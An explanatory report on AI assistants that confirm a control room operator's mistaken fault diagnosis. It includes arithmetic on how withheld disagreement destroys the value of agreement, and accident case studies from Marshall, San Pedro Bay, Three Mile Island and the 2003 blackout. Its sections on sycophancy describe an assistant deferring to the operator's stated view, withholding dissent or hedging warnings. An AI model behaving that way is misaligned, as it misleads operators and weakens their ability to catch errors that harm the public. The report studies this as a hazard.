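# AI assistants that confirm a control room operator's mistaken diagnosis

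## How operators diagnose faults, and what an assistant's agreement is worth

Control room operators run power grids, pipelines, water systems and industrial plants remotely. When something goes wrong, they work out the cause from alarms and instrument readings. Some can now also consult an operator assistant, which is software that helps them interpret plant or network data. Most newer assistants are built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, so an operator can describe a disturbance and get an answer in plain words. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), from the Halden project, a nuclear safety research programme in Norway, lists open questions about these tools: whether the model should suggest possible causes or give a final diagnosis, whether it would have to be right every time, and whether operators will trust it even when it fails.

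When an assistant backs a wrong diagnosis that the operator has already made, the operator loses a chance to catch the mistake and probably becomes surer of it. How much is lost depends on how much the assistant's agreement was worth as evidence, which we can estimate roughly with simple arithmetic.

### What the operator can and cannot see

The US pipeline regulator's control room rule, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety: Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), describes the work of a controller, the pipeline industry's word for the operator on shift. A large pipeline can run for hundreds or thousands of miles, mostly underground. Sensors along it send pressures, flow rates and valve positions to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which displays them to the controller. The controller can often operate valves and pumps through the same system, or send someone out to do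 it.

Every number on those screens has come through a sensor, a communications link and some software, and any of them can fail. PHMSA warned that incorrect, delayed, missing or badly displayed data may confuse even a well-trained controller. If the pressure reading at one pumping station starts to fall, the pipe may be leaking, a pump upstream may have stopped, or the pressure transmitter, which measures and reports the pressure, may be failing. Nobody in the room can see the pipe, so the diagnosis is a hypothesis. The explanation the operator currently acts on is the working hypothesis, and it can be badly wrong. In 2010, controllers mistook the signs of a pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan, for a vapour gap in an intact line.

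Leak detection software does not remove the uncertainty. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines it, with appropriate caution, as a tool that alerts staff to a "possible" anomaly that "may be indicative" of a release.

Alarms are meant to narrow the operator's search for a fault. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends that every alarm point to a condition needing timely attention and have a defined response. In a serious disturbance, alarms tend to stop narrowing the search, because one fault can set them off in much of the connected equipment. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood as a rate of alarms too high for the operator to manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in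 Milford Haven, Wales, staff had faced alarms for five hours. According to IChemE's *ISC Safety Lore Issue No10*, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last ten minutes, one every two to three seconds. People in that position cancel alarms to stop the nuisance, without necessarily taking in what each one meant. Software that could read the whole list has an obvious appeal, and Bye suggests alarm patterns as a possible use for language models.

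Procedures are the other main support. Nuclear plants make extensive use of symptom-based emergency procedures, which direct the crew by plant readings such as pressure, so that the crew can respond to an event without first diagnosing it. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 literature review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives two reasons why a wrong diagnosis still matters. Operators think ahead of the procedures by forming an explanation, working out what else they should see if it is correct, and looking for that. The procedures also sometimes do not fit the event.

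The review's example comes from the Crystal River 3 reactor in Florida. A spray valve stuck open and slowly lowered the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, while the control room indicator showed the valve closed. The operators could not see why pressure was falling, and their procedures did not prompt them to check the valve. They raised reactor power to bring the pressure back up. Later, after the reactor had shut itself down, they temporarily bypassed some safety features. A senior shift superintendent thought through the ways pressure could leak away and ended the episode by closing another valve in the same spray line.

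Control rooms also have people whose job is to think separately from the crew. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021) describes how the NRC created one such post, the shift technical advisor, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The advisor has a technical degree or an engineering licence, advises the shift supervisor during abnormal events, and under the original guidance has no duties at the controls. From 1985 the NRC let plants combine the post with that of a senior operator. According to an NRC white paper, Jesse Ebersole, a member of the agency's reactor safety committee, objected that a third party's different perspective would have prevented some accidents. By 2021 NRC staff had accepted a control room with no such advisor for NuScale's small reactors. Their reasons included displays that track the critical safety functions automatically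 and a design that needs very little from its operators.

So software has already taken over part of the advisor's work. It is less clear that software brings the advisor's independence.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) stresses that it is mostly unwitting and appears even when people have no stake in the answer. In a common form, people ask how likely an observation is if their favoured explanation is true, but never how likely it is if that explanation is false. For example, a controller who suspects the pressure transmitter is faulty looks up its maintenance record, finds two earlier faults and takes them as support, but the record could look the same if the line were leaking.

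Fixation means keeping a diagnosis after evidence has arrived that should have changed it. *Behind Human Error*, a study of accidents by David Woods and colleagues, points out that the first assessment is usually reasonable given what people knew at the time. The failure comes later, when the situation changes and they don't revise the assessment. Fixated operators may seem stubborn, rechecking the same gauge again and again, or calm, explaining away each odd reading. A crew can also jump between many explanations without ever considering the correct one. The book also cautions about hindsight, since some contrary readings really are false alarms, and a good operator ignores them. Confirmation bias can produce fixation, but so can overload or failing to think of the alternative.

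Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automation missed it, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that the related problem of complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. An alarm flood fits that description. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that in medicine the bias is reportedly strongest when the machine reports that a case is normal. The control room counterpart would be an assistant that reports that a transmitter is faulty and there is no leak.

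Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of this bias. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure. The Act's wording fits an operator who relies on the system better than one who reached a diagnosis alone and then had the system agree.

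Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view the user has stated, and researchers have measured it many times. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the response moves towards it, and this compromises independent judgment, so genuine agreement does not count. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts, from social sycophancy, such as excessive praise or indirectness, where the judgment may not change. In a control room, a shifted judgment is the greater danger, though indirectness could make a warning less clear.

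A controller can show confirmation bias without an assistant. Automation bias requires an automated aid but no prior opinion from the controller, and sycophancy requires a user who has revealed what they think. In practice, the three reinforce each other. A controller looking for support states a view, the model favours it, and the controller is reassured and stops checking.

### Four routes to false confirmation

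False confirmation is output from an aid that supports a wrong diagnosis, whatever the reason. Different reasons call for different remedies, and the four categories used below are original to this report. In each case, the line is leaking and the controller believes the pressure transmitter is failing.

One route is deference. The assistant has readings that point to a leak, and would have named a leak if nobody had given an opinion, but it agrees with the controller, who has typed that the transmitter is failing. Of the four routes, only this one is sycophancy. It need not involve a false statement, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts omitting a relevant concern and matching the user's level of certainty as forms of sycophancy. A tester can detect deference by presenting the same readings with a different stated view, or with none, and checking whether the answer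 changes.

The obvious remedies are to train the tendency out of the model or to get its diagnosis before the controller gives one, but both have drawbacks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as one way a useful ability, revising an answer when new information comes in, can fail. The model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight, and training it to do this less risks making it less responsive to context in general. A controller who reports that a technician is working on the transmitter has supplied a fact, and the assistant should change its answer.

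An assistant can also confirm a wrong diagnosis because it relies on the same faulty data as the operator. Suppose a flow meter has stuck at its normal value. The controller reads it and concludes that nothing is escaping. The assistant reads the same meter and would reach the same conclusion without hearing the controller's view, so eliminating sycophancy would not prevent this error. An assistant can fail in the same way if it relies on the same faulty hydraulic model as the operator's displays. At Crystal River, an assistant that took its data from the panel would have received data showing a closed valve. A measurement that does not share the fault, or a person at the site, can help.

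The assistant can also give an accurate answer to a one-sided question. The controller asks whether this type of transmitter can drift low, and the assistant correctly says that it can and cites documented cases. The controller becomes more confident in the diagnosis without having asked what else would produce the same reading.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what repeated exchanges like this do to a perfectly rational user. The user starts with some evidence d₀, settles on a hypothesis h*, and tells the assistant. The assistant then supplies an example d₁ of the sort one would expect if h* were true, and the user, who takes it for an unbiased sample of reality, updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses a user might have picked and the examples the assistant might supply, the result is

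E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, then, users' beliefs end up exactly where they started, no closer to the truth. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit h* and grows steadily surer of it. The argument holds even for an unbiased user.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. They guessed three times, and a chatbot showed them another sequence between guesses. When the chatbot's sequences were chosen without regard to the participant's guess, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the sequences fitted the guess and 5.9% with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions on how to choose. Batista and Griffiths call the effect sycophancy, but every sequence in the condition that fitted the guess also obeyed the true rule,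 so the chatbot's behavior was closer to selecting true examples than to telling people flattering falsehoods. A five-minute puzzle is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a control room, but the mechanism requires only a user who tests one explanation and an assistant that keeps to it.

An assistant can compensate for a one-sided question by naming a competing explanation and suggesting an observation or test whose result would depend on which explanation is right. For the suspect transmitter, that could be a reading from a second gauge on the same stretch of pipe.

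The last case is ambiguous output that the operator reads as support. For example, the assistant writes that the readings are consistent with a transmitter fault, although a release cannot be excluded, and an operator with forty alarms waiting reads only the first half. The operator misses the warning because of its wording and layout, and designers would have to test any fix on busy people. This case overlaps with deference, because *From Preference Data to Personalization* also lists hedged, balanced-sounding agreement as a form of sycophancy. Presenting the case again without the operator's opinion also helps separate the two, because if the hedge remains, the cause is the writing rather than deference.

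### What agreement is worth

Suppose a disturbance has exactly two possible causes, a leak and a failing transmitter. The operator picks the right one 80% of the time and the assistant 90%. Their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

Over 1,000 disturbances, the operator and the assistant are both right in 720 (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong in 20 (0.2 × 0.1). Because there are only two possible causes, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree in 740 cases and are right in 720 of those, or 97.3%. They disagree in the other 260, where the assistant is right in 180 and the operator in 80.

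If the assistant reports agreement in half the cases where it disagrees, regardless of who is right, it agrees 130 more times. The operator is right in 40 of those cases and wrong in 90.

| Disagreements withheld | Agreements the operator sees | Of those, diagnosis right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 720 | 97.3% |
| Half | 870 | 760 | 87.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80.0% |

In the bottom row, the operator is right 80% of the time, the same as before consulting the assistant, so the agreement gave the operator no information. Nickerson explains this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The further this ratio is from 1, the more informative the observation. The candid assistant agrees 90% of the time when the operator is right and 10% of the time when the operator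 is wrong, a ratio of 9. An assistant that withholds half its disagreements agrees 95% of the time when the operator is right and 55% when the operator is wrong, a ratio of about 1.7. If it withholds all of them, the ratio is 1.

The operator cannot tell when the assistant is withholding a disagreement. An operator who believes the assistant is candid expects about one agreed diagnosis in 37 to be wrong, but when the assistant withholds half its disagreements, one in eight is wrong. The assistant is still right in 90 of the 130 disagreements it does voice, the same 69% as before, so a plant that judged it by the accuracy of its warnings would not detect the problem.

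Real disturbances often have more than two possible causes, but errors are not spread randomly among them. If they were, two independent mistakes would seldom match, and an agreed diagnosis would be right more than 97.3% of the time. *Behind Human Error* describes garden-path problems, in which strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer and weaker cues pointing to the right one come later. The early cues could well lead the operator and the assistant to the same mistake.

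### When the operator is usually right

There is a good case for an outspoken assistant when the operator is wrong one time in five, but most disturbances are probably easier to diagnose than that. Suppose the operator is wrong in only 2% of cases, and the assistant is still independent, candid and 90% accurate.

The operator now misdiagnoses 20 of 1,000 disturbances. The assistant dissents, meaning it tells the operator that the working hypothesis may be wrong, in 18 of those 20. It also dissents wrongly in a tenth of the 980 cases the operator got right, which is 98 cases. Of its 116 dissents, 18 (15.5%) are therefore justified. In this two-cause model, most dissents are right only if the assistant is more accurate than the operator, which here means more than 98% accurate.

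Operators who find that five out of six warnings are wrong may start dismissing them, as people cancel nuisance alarms. *Behind Human Error* asks how much evidence that a machine expert is wrong should justify overriding it. On these numbers, an operator who always overrode this assistant would be right 84.5% of the time. Someone could fairly conclude that the assistant should not give these warnings.

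When the assistant dissents, the chance that the operator's diagnosis is wrong rises from 2% to 15.5%, nearly eight times higher. Whether the operator should act on the dissent depends on what acting would involve. If it means shutting down a pipeline, a false dissent is expensive. If it means a two-minute look at a second gauge, the check is worth making whenever it costs less than about 15% of the loss it would prevent, assuming that the gauge shows conclusively whether the diagnosis is right.

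The 2% is also an average. Operators may well turn to an assistant mostly when a case puzzles them, and in cases where they are wrong one time in five, the same assistant's dissent is right 69% of the time. The relevant figure is therefore the operator's error rate in the cases where the assistant gives an opinion. An assistant could also hold back its weakest objections, which is useful when this removes more false dissents than justified ones. A sycophantic assistant doesn't select objections this way, because it withholds them in response to the operator's stated view, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

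### What shared sensors do to the arithmetic

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, but an assistant that relies on the same instruments as the operator does not meet that assumption. A common-cause failure is an engineering term for one fault defeating several protections at once, and Bye asks whether AI will introduce common-cause failures that nobody thinks about now.

Suppose the operator is still right 80% of the time and the assistant 90%, but in 50 of the 1,000 disturbances a bad reading leads both to the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent in the other 950, they are wrong together in about 58 cases instead of 20. When they agree, they are right 92.9% of the time instead of 97.3%. The assistant contradicts about 142 of the operator's 200 mistakes, down from 180. If every one of the assistant's errors came from a reading that also misled the operator,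 they would be right in only 88.9% of the cases where they agree. That is nearly as bad as when the assistant withholds half of its disagreements, even though here it withholds none.

The assistant's disagreement, however, becomes more reliable when failures are shared. In the example with 50 shared failures, its disagreement is right 77% of the time, up from 69%, because it makes fewer mistakes that the operator doesn't share. But it also disagrees less often, and never in the 50 cases where the shared reading misled them both.

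Separate accuracy scores for the operator and the assistant don't show how often both are wrong at once, since the scores are the same in every version of the example. To measure that, a plant would have to test both on the same disturbances, including some with failed instruments, and count the cases that both misdiagnose.

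## Accident investigations: when advisers and instruments supported the wrong explanation

Investigators of serious accidents reconstruct who believed what, often minute by minute. Official inquiries into two oil pipeline leaks, a reactor accident and a blackout describe cases in which both the operators and the experts or instruments they relied on were wrong. None involved a language model. The pipeline leak at Marshall, Michigan, is the closest parallel to an operator assistant, because the adviser there was a person interpreting specialist software.

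### Marshall, 2010: an expert supplies the wrong cause

On the evening of 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline, Line 6B, burst in a wetland near Marshall. Its owner, Enbridge, ran the line from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. Staff there did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours, and in that time they restarted the pumps twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), puts the spill at 843,444 gallons and attributes 81% of it to the two restarts.

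The staff believed they were dealing with column separation, a gap in the column of oil that fills a pipeline. It forms where the pressure falls below the oil's vapour pressure and some of the oil turns to vapour, usually near high ground. Operators close the gap by raising the pressure, for example by pumping in more oil, but if the pipe has burst, this pumps oil into the ground. A rupture also empties part of the pipe, so leak detection software can show signs of column separation whether or not the pipe has burst.

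Enbridge's software was the Material Balance System (MBS), a hydraulic model that ran alongside the SCADA system. It calculated the expected flow in each section from live pressures, flows, temperatures and densities, and compared the result with the flow meter readings. A large enough mismatch over 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours set off an alarm, and the 5-minute alarms indicated the largest leaks. The model assumed a pipe full of liquid, so column separation made it unreliable. An operator and a shift lead told investigators they had no training in the software. Since 2008 the control centre had employed MBS analysts to interpret the alarms.

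American Petroleum Institute guidance at the time already described software that could identify an alarm's cause, or the probability of that cause, as desirable. At Enbridge, a human analyst was responsible for identifying the cause of an alarm.

The line burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms appeared at once, and the operator attributed the pressure alarms to the shutdown. A 5-minute MBS alarm had followed by 6:03. The operator told a shift lead, who contacted the analyst on duty, whom NTSB calls analyst A. At 6:05 analyst A phoned the operator and explained that column separation near the Marshall pumping station had caused the alarm. According to the investigators, analyst A was the first person to propose this. The operator then attributed the low pressure at Marshall to column separation too. The MBS alarm cleared within minutes, which wrongly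 reassured the operator and a colleague. MBS alarms clear after any shutdown, once the oil stops flowing.

Enbridge required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff whenever three leak triggers occurred together, even if the crew did not know the cause. The triggers included a sudden pressure drop, a pumping station shutting itself down as pressure fell, and an MBS alarm, and all three had occurred by 6:03. Nobody made the calls, and from 6:05 the crew had an explanation that seemed to make them unnecessary.

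The night shift started the line at 4:04 a.m. and had an MBS alarm by 4:12. Analyst B, now on duty, told the night operator that the cause was column separation. Analyst A had never operated a pipeline, but analyst B had done so for 20 years, so inexperience does not explain the error. After ten minutes of pumping, the pressure downstream of Marshall was still below 1 psi (pound per square inch). Enbridge's procedure required a shutdown if column separation lasted ten minutes, but a shift lead and analyst B told the operator to keep pumping. Another shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the line, and estimated that 20 minutes would be enough.

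At about 5:00 a.m. the operator reported that this time had run out. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end, in Sarnia, Ontario, had received only 71,062 gallons in nearly an hour. The shift lead told the operator to stop. Another Enbridge procedure also applied, which required staff to follow the steps for a confirmed leak if the volumes entering and leaving the line differed by more than 10%, or if the pressure did not rise to match the imbalance.

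At 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who brought analyst B into the call. They asked about the missing oil, and analyst B said it was filling the gap in the line instead of flowing to Sarnia. The shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid. Analyst B said it was "false", because the MBS was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor told them to try again.

The reasoning was circular because it assumed that there was column separation, which was the point in question. Column separation would have made the MBS unreliable, but an unreliable alarm is not evidence for or against a leak, whereas a false alarm means that there is no leak. Enbridge's flowchart for analysts distinguished the two. The analyst was to report that the software showed column separation and was not reliable, and to leave the decision on starting the line to the operator. The control room staff,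 however, expected to hear either "valid" or "false", and neither word appeared in the flowchart. Analyst B later told investigators that it was the operator's job to examine the pressures and decide whether there was a leak, so the analysts and the control room staff may each have thought that the other had checked.

At least two people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the night operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking." The Sarnia operator, who could follow the restart on a screen there, later told investigators about raising the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and analyst B. By this account, analyst B dismissed the concern, and the Sarnia operator, busy with other problems, did not pursue it. The second restart, from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., produced many more alarms, and the pressure downstream of Marshall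 never rose above 4 psi. Afterwards the night operator told Sarnia that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong."

The night operator had thought of the right diagnosis and had the authority to shut the line down and keep it down, but the analyst, whose job was to interpret leak alarms, did not support that diagnosis. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the de facto team leader, and that the operator, shift lead and supervisor had not looked for other explanations. It compared Marshall with two earlier accidents in which the person in charge deferred to someone who seemed to know better. At Detroit in 1990, an airline captain just back from a long absence relied on the first officer's directions and taxied onto an active runway. In Alaska in 2007, a ship's officer on a first watch left the navigation to a helmsman, who ran the ship onto rocks.

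Analyst A proposed the wrong diagnosis, analyst B gave it to the next shift and then defended it, and the people with authority over the pumps went along with it. The influence ran from adviser to operator, so this was not sycophancy. Marshall is still evidence about false confirmation, because by the 6:35 call, column separation was the crew's working hypothesis and analyst B was being asked to check it. An assistant that agreed out of deference would have left the night operator in the same position, with two explanations in mind and an expert backing the wrong one.

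### Evidence that could have separated the two explanations

Much of the evidence the staff relied on would have looked the same with column separation as with a rupture. The table sorts observations from the NTSB report by how well they distinguish the two. The investigators did not assign the ratings in the last column.

| Observation | If the oil column had separated | If the pipe had burst | Tells them apart? |
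|---|---|---|---|
| MBS alarm during pumping | Common | Expected | Hardly |
| MBS alarm clears after shutdown | Expected | Expected | No |
| Nearly flat ground around Marshall | Unusual place for a gap | No bearing | Points to a rupture |
| Pressure near zero after an hour of pumping | Should have risen | Expected | Points to a rupture |
| Sarnia receives far less than goes in | Only until the gap fills | As long as pumping continues | Points to a rupture, more strongly with time |
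| No calls to Enbridge from the public | Expected | Depends on witnesses knowing whom to call | Points weakly to separation |

The ground between Marshall and the next pumping station rose by only about 30 feet overall. The control room had elevation profiles, past alarms and pressure trends, but neither shift's operators looked at them first to rule out a leak. These were discriminating checks, meaning that their results would differ depending on which explanation was correct, and they didn't require sending anyone to Michigan.

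The analysts had some reason to expect column separation. Analyst B said that it accounted for three out of five calls in a typical shift, but that figure appears to cover all of Analyst B's lines. On Line 6B, the control centre had attributed only three MBS alarms to column separation in the year before the rupture, none of them near Marshall. The analysts' general experience therefore supported the explanation more than the record for this stretch of pipe did.

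Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when staff in its Edmonton control centre blamed column separation and instrument error for the signs of a rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. They kept pumping for more than an hour, and the line spilled 1.7 million gallons. The company responded by introducing the ten-minute limit, but according to one operator, staff had become used to exceeding it by 2010. The limit was useful because it applied when nobody knew what was wrong, but an analyst's confident explanation made it seem not to apply.

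The operator who took over on Monday morning came closest of anyone at Enbridge to overturning the diagnosis. This operator reviewed the recorded data, found the large pressure drop at Marshall during the shutdown, and told a shift lead. At 10:16 another shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager did not think so, suspected a computer or instrument fault, and pointed out that nobody had phoned to report a leak. The manager was also content for the control centre to restart the line.

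People near Marshall had been calling 911 since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters searched for natural gas, found none and left, and neither they nor the 911 dispatchers contacted Enbridge. The NTSB attributed their handling of the calls to confirmation bias, citing Nickerson's review. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and by 11:18 the control centre was closing valves on either side of the break.

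### San Pedro Bay, 2021: a correct alarm with a wrong location

At Marshall, a person explained the alarm away. Eleven years later, off Huntington Beach, California, a leak detection system correctly detected an oil leak but reported the wrong location, which made it easier for the crew to dismiss the warning.

The pipeline carried crude oil 17.3 miles from the offshore Platform Elly to a pumping station in Long Beach. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors across it in a storm. The damaged pipe cracked gradually, and on 1 October it began to leak. NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) records eight leak alarms between 4:10 that afternoon and 5:28 the next morning. The company's procedure, in bold red letters, required staff to shut the pipeline down if the system indicated a leak, but the controllers stopped and restarted the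 pumps seven times before shutting down for good at 6:04 a.m. About 588 barrels escaped, and the damage was estimated at $160 million. The pipeline regulator PHMSA calculated that only about 34 barrels had escaped in the first five minutes after the first alarm.

The controllers had an explanation for the alarms that did not involve a leak. For several hours that day, a tank on the platform had failed to separate water from the oil properly, and the mixture entering the pipeline was about 50% water instead of the usual 0.5%. The crew fixed the tank at about 4:00 p.m., and the first leak alarm came ten minutes later. The day controller assumed that the water had upset the readings. The control room had also received alarms all day for lost communication with the shore, which the day controller said "happens to us all the time". NTSB later compared the records and found no correlation between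 the communication alarms and the leak alarms.

The night controller had got up early to help with the tank and was there for the first two leak alarms, and the two controllers agreed on how to respond. The NTSB mentions this agreement when it discounts fatigue as the cause of the error, although the day controller had slept only about two hours the night before. The agreement is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because both controllers had just been dealing with the water problem and were looking at the same screen.

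That screen placed the leak at "Mile 0", the platform. The system estimated the location from two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to the operating company's oil spill plan, the estimate was more accurate for larger leaks, and for leaks above 20% of the flow it could come within 5% of the distance between the meters. The display did not show the controllers this uncertainty. They had a field operator check the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline. The operator found no oil because the leak was under the bay. NTSB found that these inspections wrongly strengthened the controllers' belief that the alarms were false.

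How much an inspection like this should change a controller's mind depends on how reliable the estimated location is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the line is leaking. If the location is reliable enough that a leak would show at the platform 95% of the time, finding no oil there should lower that estimate to about 2%. If a leak would show there only 10% of the time, finding no oil should lower it only to about 28%. The controllers' check was sensible, but their conclusion would be justified only if the location were reliable.

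They made several other checks during the night, most of them on the equipment:

| Time | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5:10 p.m. | Stopped the pump to let the line settle | Alarm returned after restart |
| About 8:00 p.m. | Rebooted the leak detection system | Alarm returned after restart |
| 9:12 p.m. | Switched to the other flow meter | Alarm returned |
| 12:20 to 2:20 a.m. | Compared the volumes at both ends by hand | 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing |
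| 3:30 to 5:10 a.m. | Sent a boat along the route in the dark | No oil seen |
| From 7:10 a.m. | Sent the boat again in daylight | Oil seen at 8:09 |

After each of the seven restarts, the alarm returned within 10 to 17 minutes. In hindsight that looks like a pipe that leaks faster under pressure, but it was less clear at the time because the readings at the two ends also diverge for a few minutes whenever a pump starts. The comparison by hand was a better test because it did not rely on the software's conclusion, and it showed that oil was missing. But the controllers treated a search by spotlight and flashlight as stronger evidence than two hours of meter readings. When the boat crew reported finding nothing at 5:10 a.m., the controllers restarted the pump a minute later.

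Outside evidence again did not reach the control room. At 6:13 p.m., about two hours after the first alarm, a ship's crew saw an oil sheen and reported it to the Coast Guard. At 6:58 p.m., a satellite image showed a possible slick less than three miles from the pipeline. The authorities did not know where the oil came from, so nobody told the operating company.

The NTSB attributed the wrong response to insufficient training. The controllers had no formal training to help them fully understand the leak detection system, and the company could not show that it had simulated an emergency shutdown of the pipeline in the previous five years. Formal training on the system might have taught them that "Mile 0" meant little. Designers could also reduce the problem by having a system report its confidence in the location separately from its confidence that there is a leak, so that an error in one does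 not discredit the other.

### Three Mile Island and the 2003 blackout: a misleading light and a silent alarm screen

In the other two cases no adviser was needed to start the error, because the control room's own equipment supported it.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to let off pressure from the reactor's cooling system and stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), found that a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean the valve had closed. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped through the valve and a drain line.

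A second instrument seemed to confirm that all was well. It showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's water at high pressure, so the operators concluded that the system had plenty of water. The reading was accurate, but the level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank while coolant drained away. The operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency water supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the reactor core would not have been damaged if they had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

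Other readings indicated that the valve was open, but the crew attributed them to ordinary causes. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe normally ran hot because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief, proper opening at the start of the accident. Each explanation was plausible on its own. An alarm for high water in the sump beneath the reactor, 11 minutes into the accident, was harder to reconcile with a closed valve.

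Closing a backup valve in the same line would quickly show whether the relief valve was stuck, because the pressure would recover, and it would also stop the leak. Someone closed it 2 hours and 22 minutes into the accident, and the pressure began to rise. Who prompted this is still disputed. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, testified that he had asked about the backup valve during a conference call. One of the operators credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. In the first two versions, the prompt came from someone who had not taken part in the original diagnosis, as with the Monday morning operator at Marshall. But because the testimony is so contradictory, it is only weak evidence that a fresh pair of eyes helps.

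The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). It originated with an alarm failure at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room computers began to fail at 2:14 p.m. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American electricity industry's reliability body, records that the operators received no new alarms after that time. They took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that the alarm processor had failed. By then FirstEnergy had begun to lose major transmission lines, and the blackout started a few minutes after 4:00 p.m.

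An alarm list with no new entries looks the same to an operator or an assistant whether the grid is quiet or the alarm software has crashed. The absence of alarms is reassuring only if someone knows that the alarms are working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists as one cause that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators aware of the state of their critical monitoring tools. The mistake mattered because, according to investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider outage by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

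### Hindsight, selection and missing counts

Investigators know the outcome, and this affects which evidence looks important to them. The NTSB correctly calls the zero pressure at Marshall a reliable indication of a leak. But the night operator was starting a line that had stood idle for ten hours, with one pumping station out of service and software that analyst B had not set up for the closed valves there, so low pressure had several possible causes. Investigators also seldom write much about the contrary readings that a crew was right to ignore.

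A larger problem is selection, because investigations usually follow damage. Enbridge's records for 2010 show averages of between 1.6 and 4.2 calls to the MBS analyst per shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 calls a year at two shifts a day. If three-fifths of them concerned column separation, as analyst B estimated, staff accepted that explanation perhaps 700 to 1,800 times a year. Most of those judgements were presumably correct, since ruptures are rare. An adviser who objected every time would have been wrong hundreds of times for each rupture like the one at Marshall. This is a reason not to demand a shutdown every time, but a much weaker reason to skip a quick check such as looking at the elevation profile.

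When a mistake does no harm, operators elsewhere may not learn from it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply because the pressurizer level was rising. The plant was running at only 9% power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and thirteen months later it did, at Three Mile Island.

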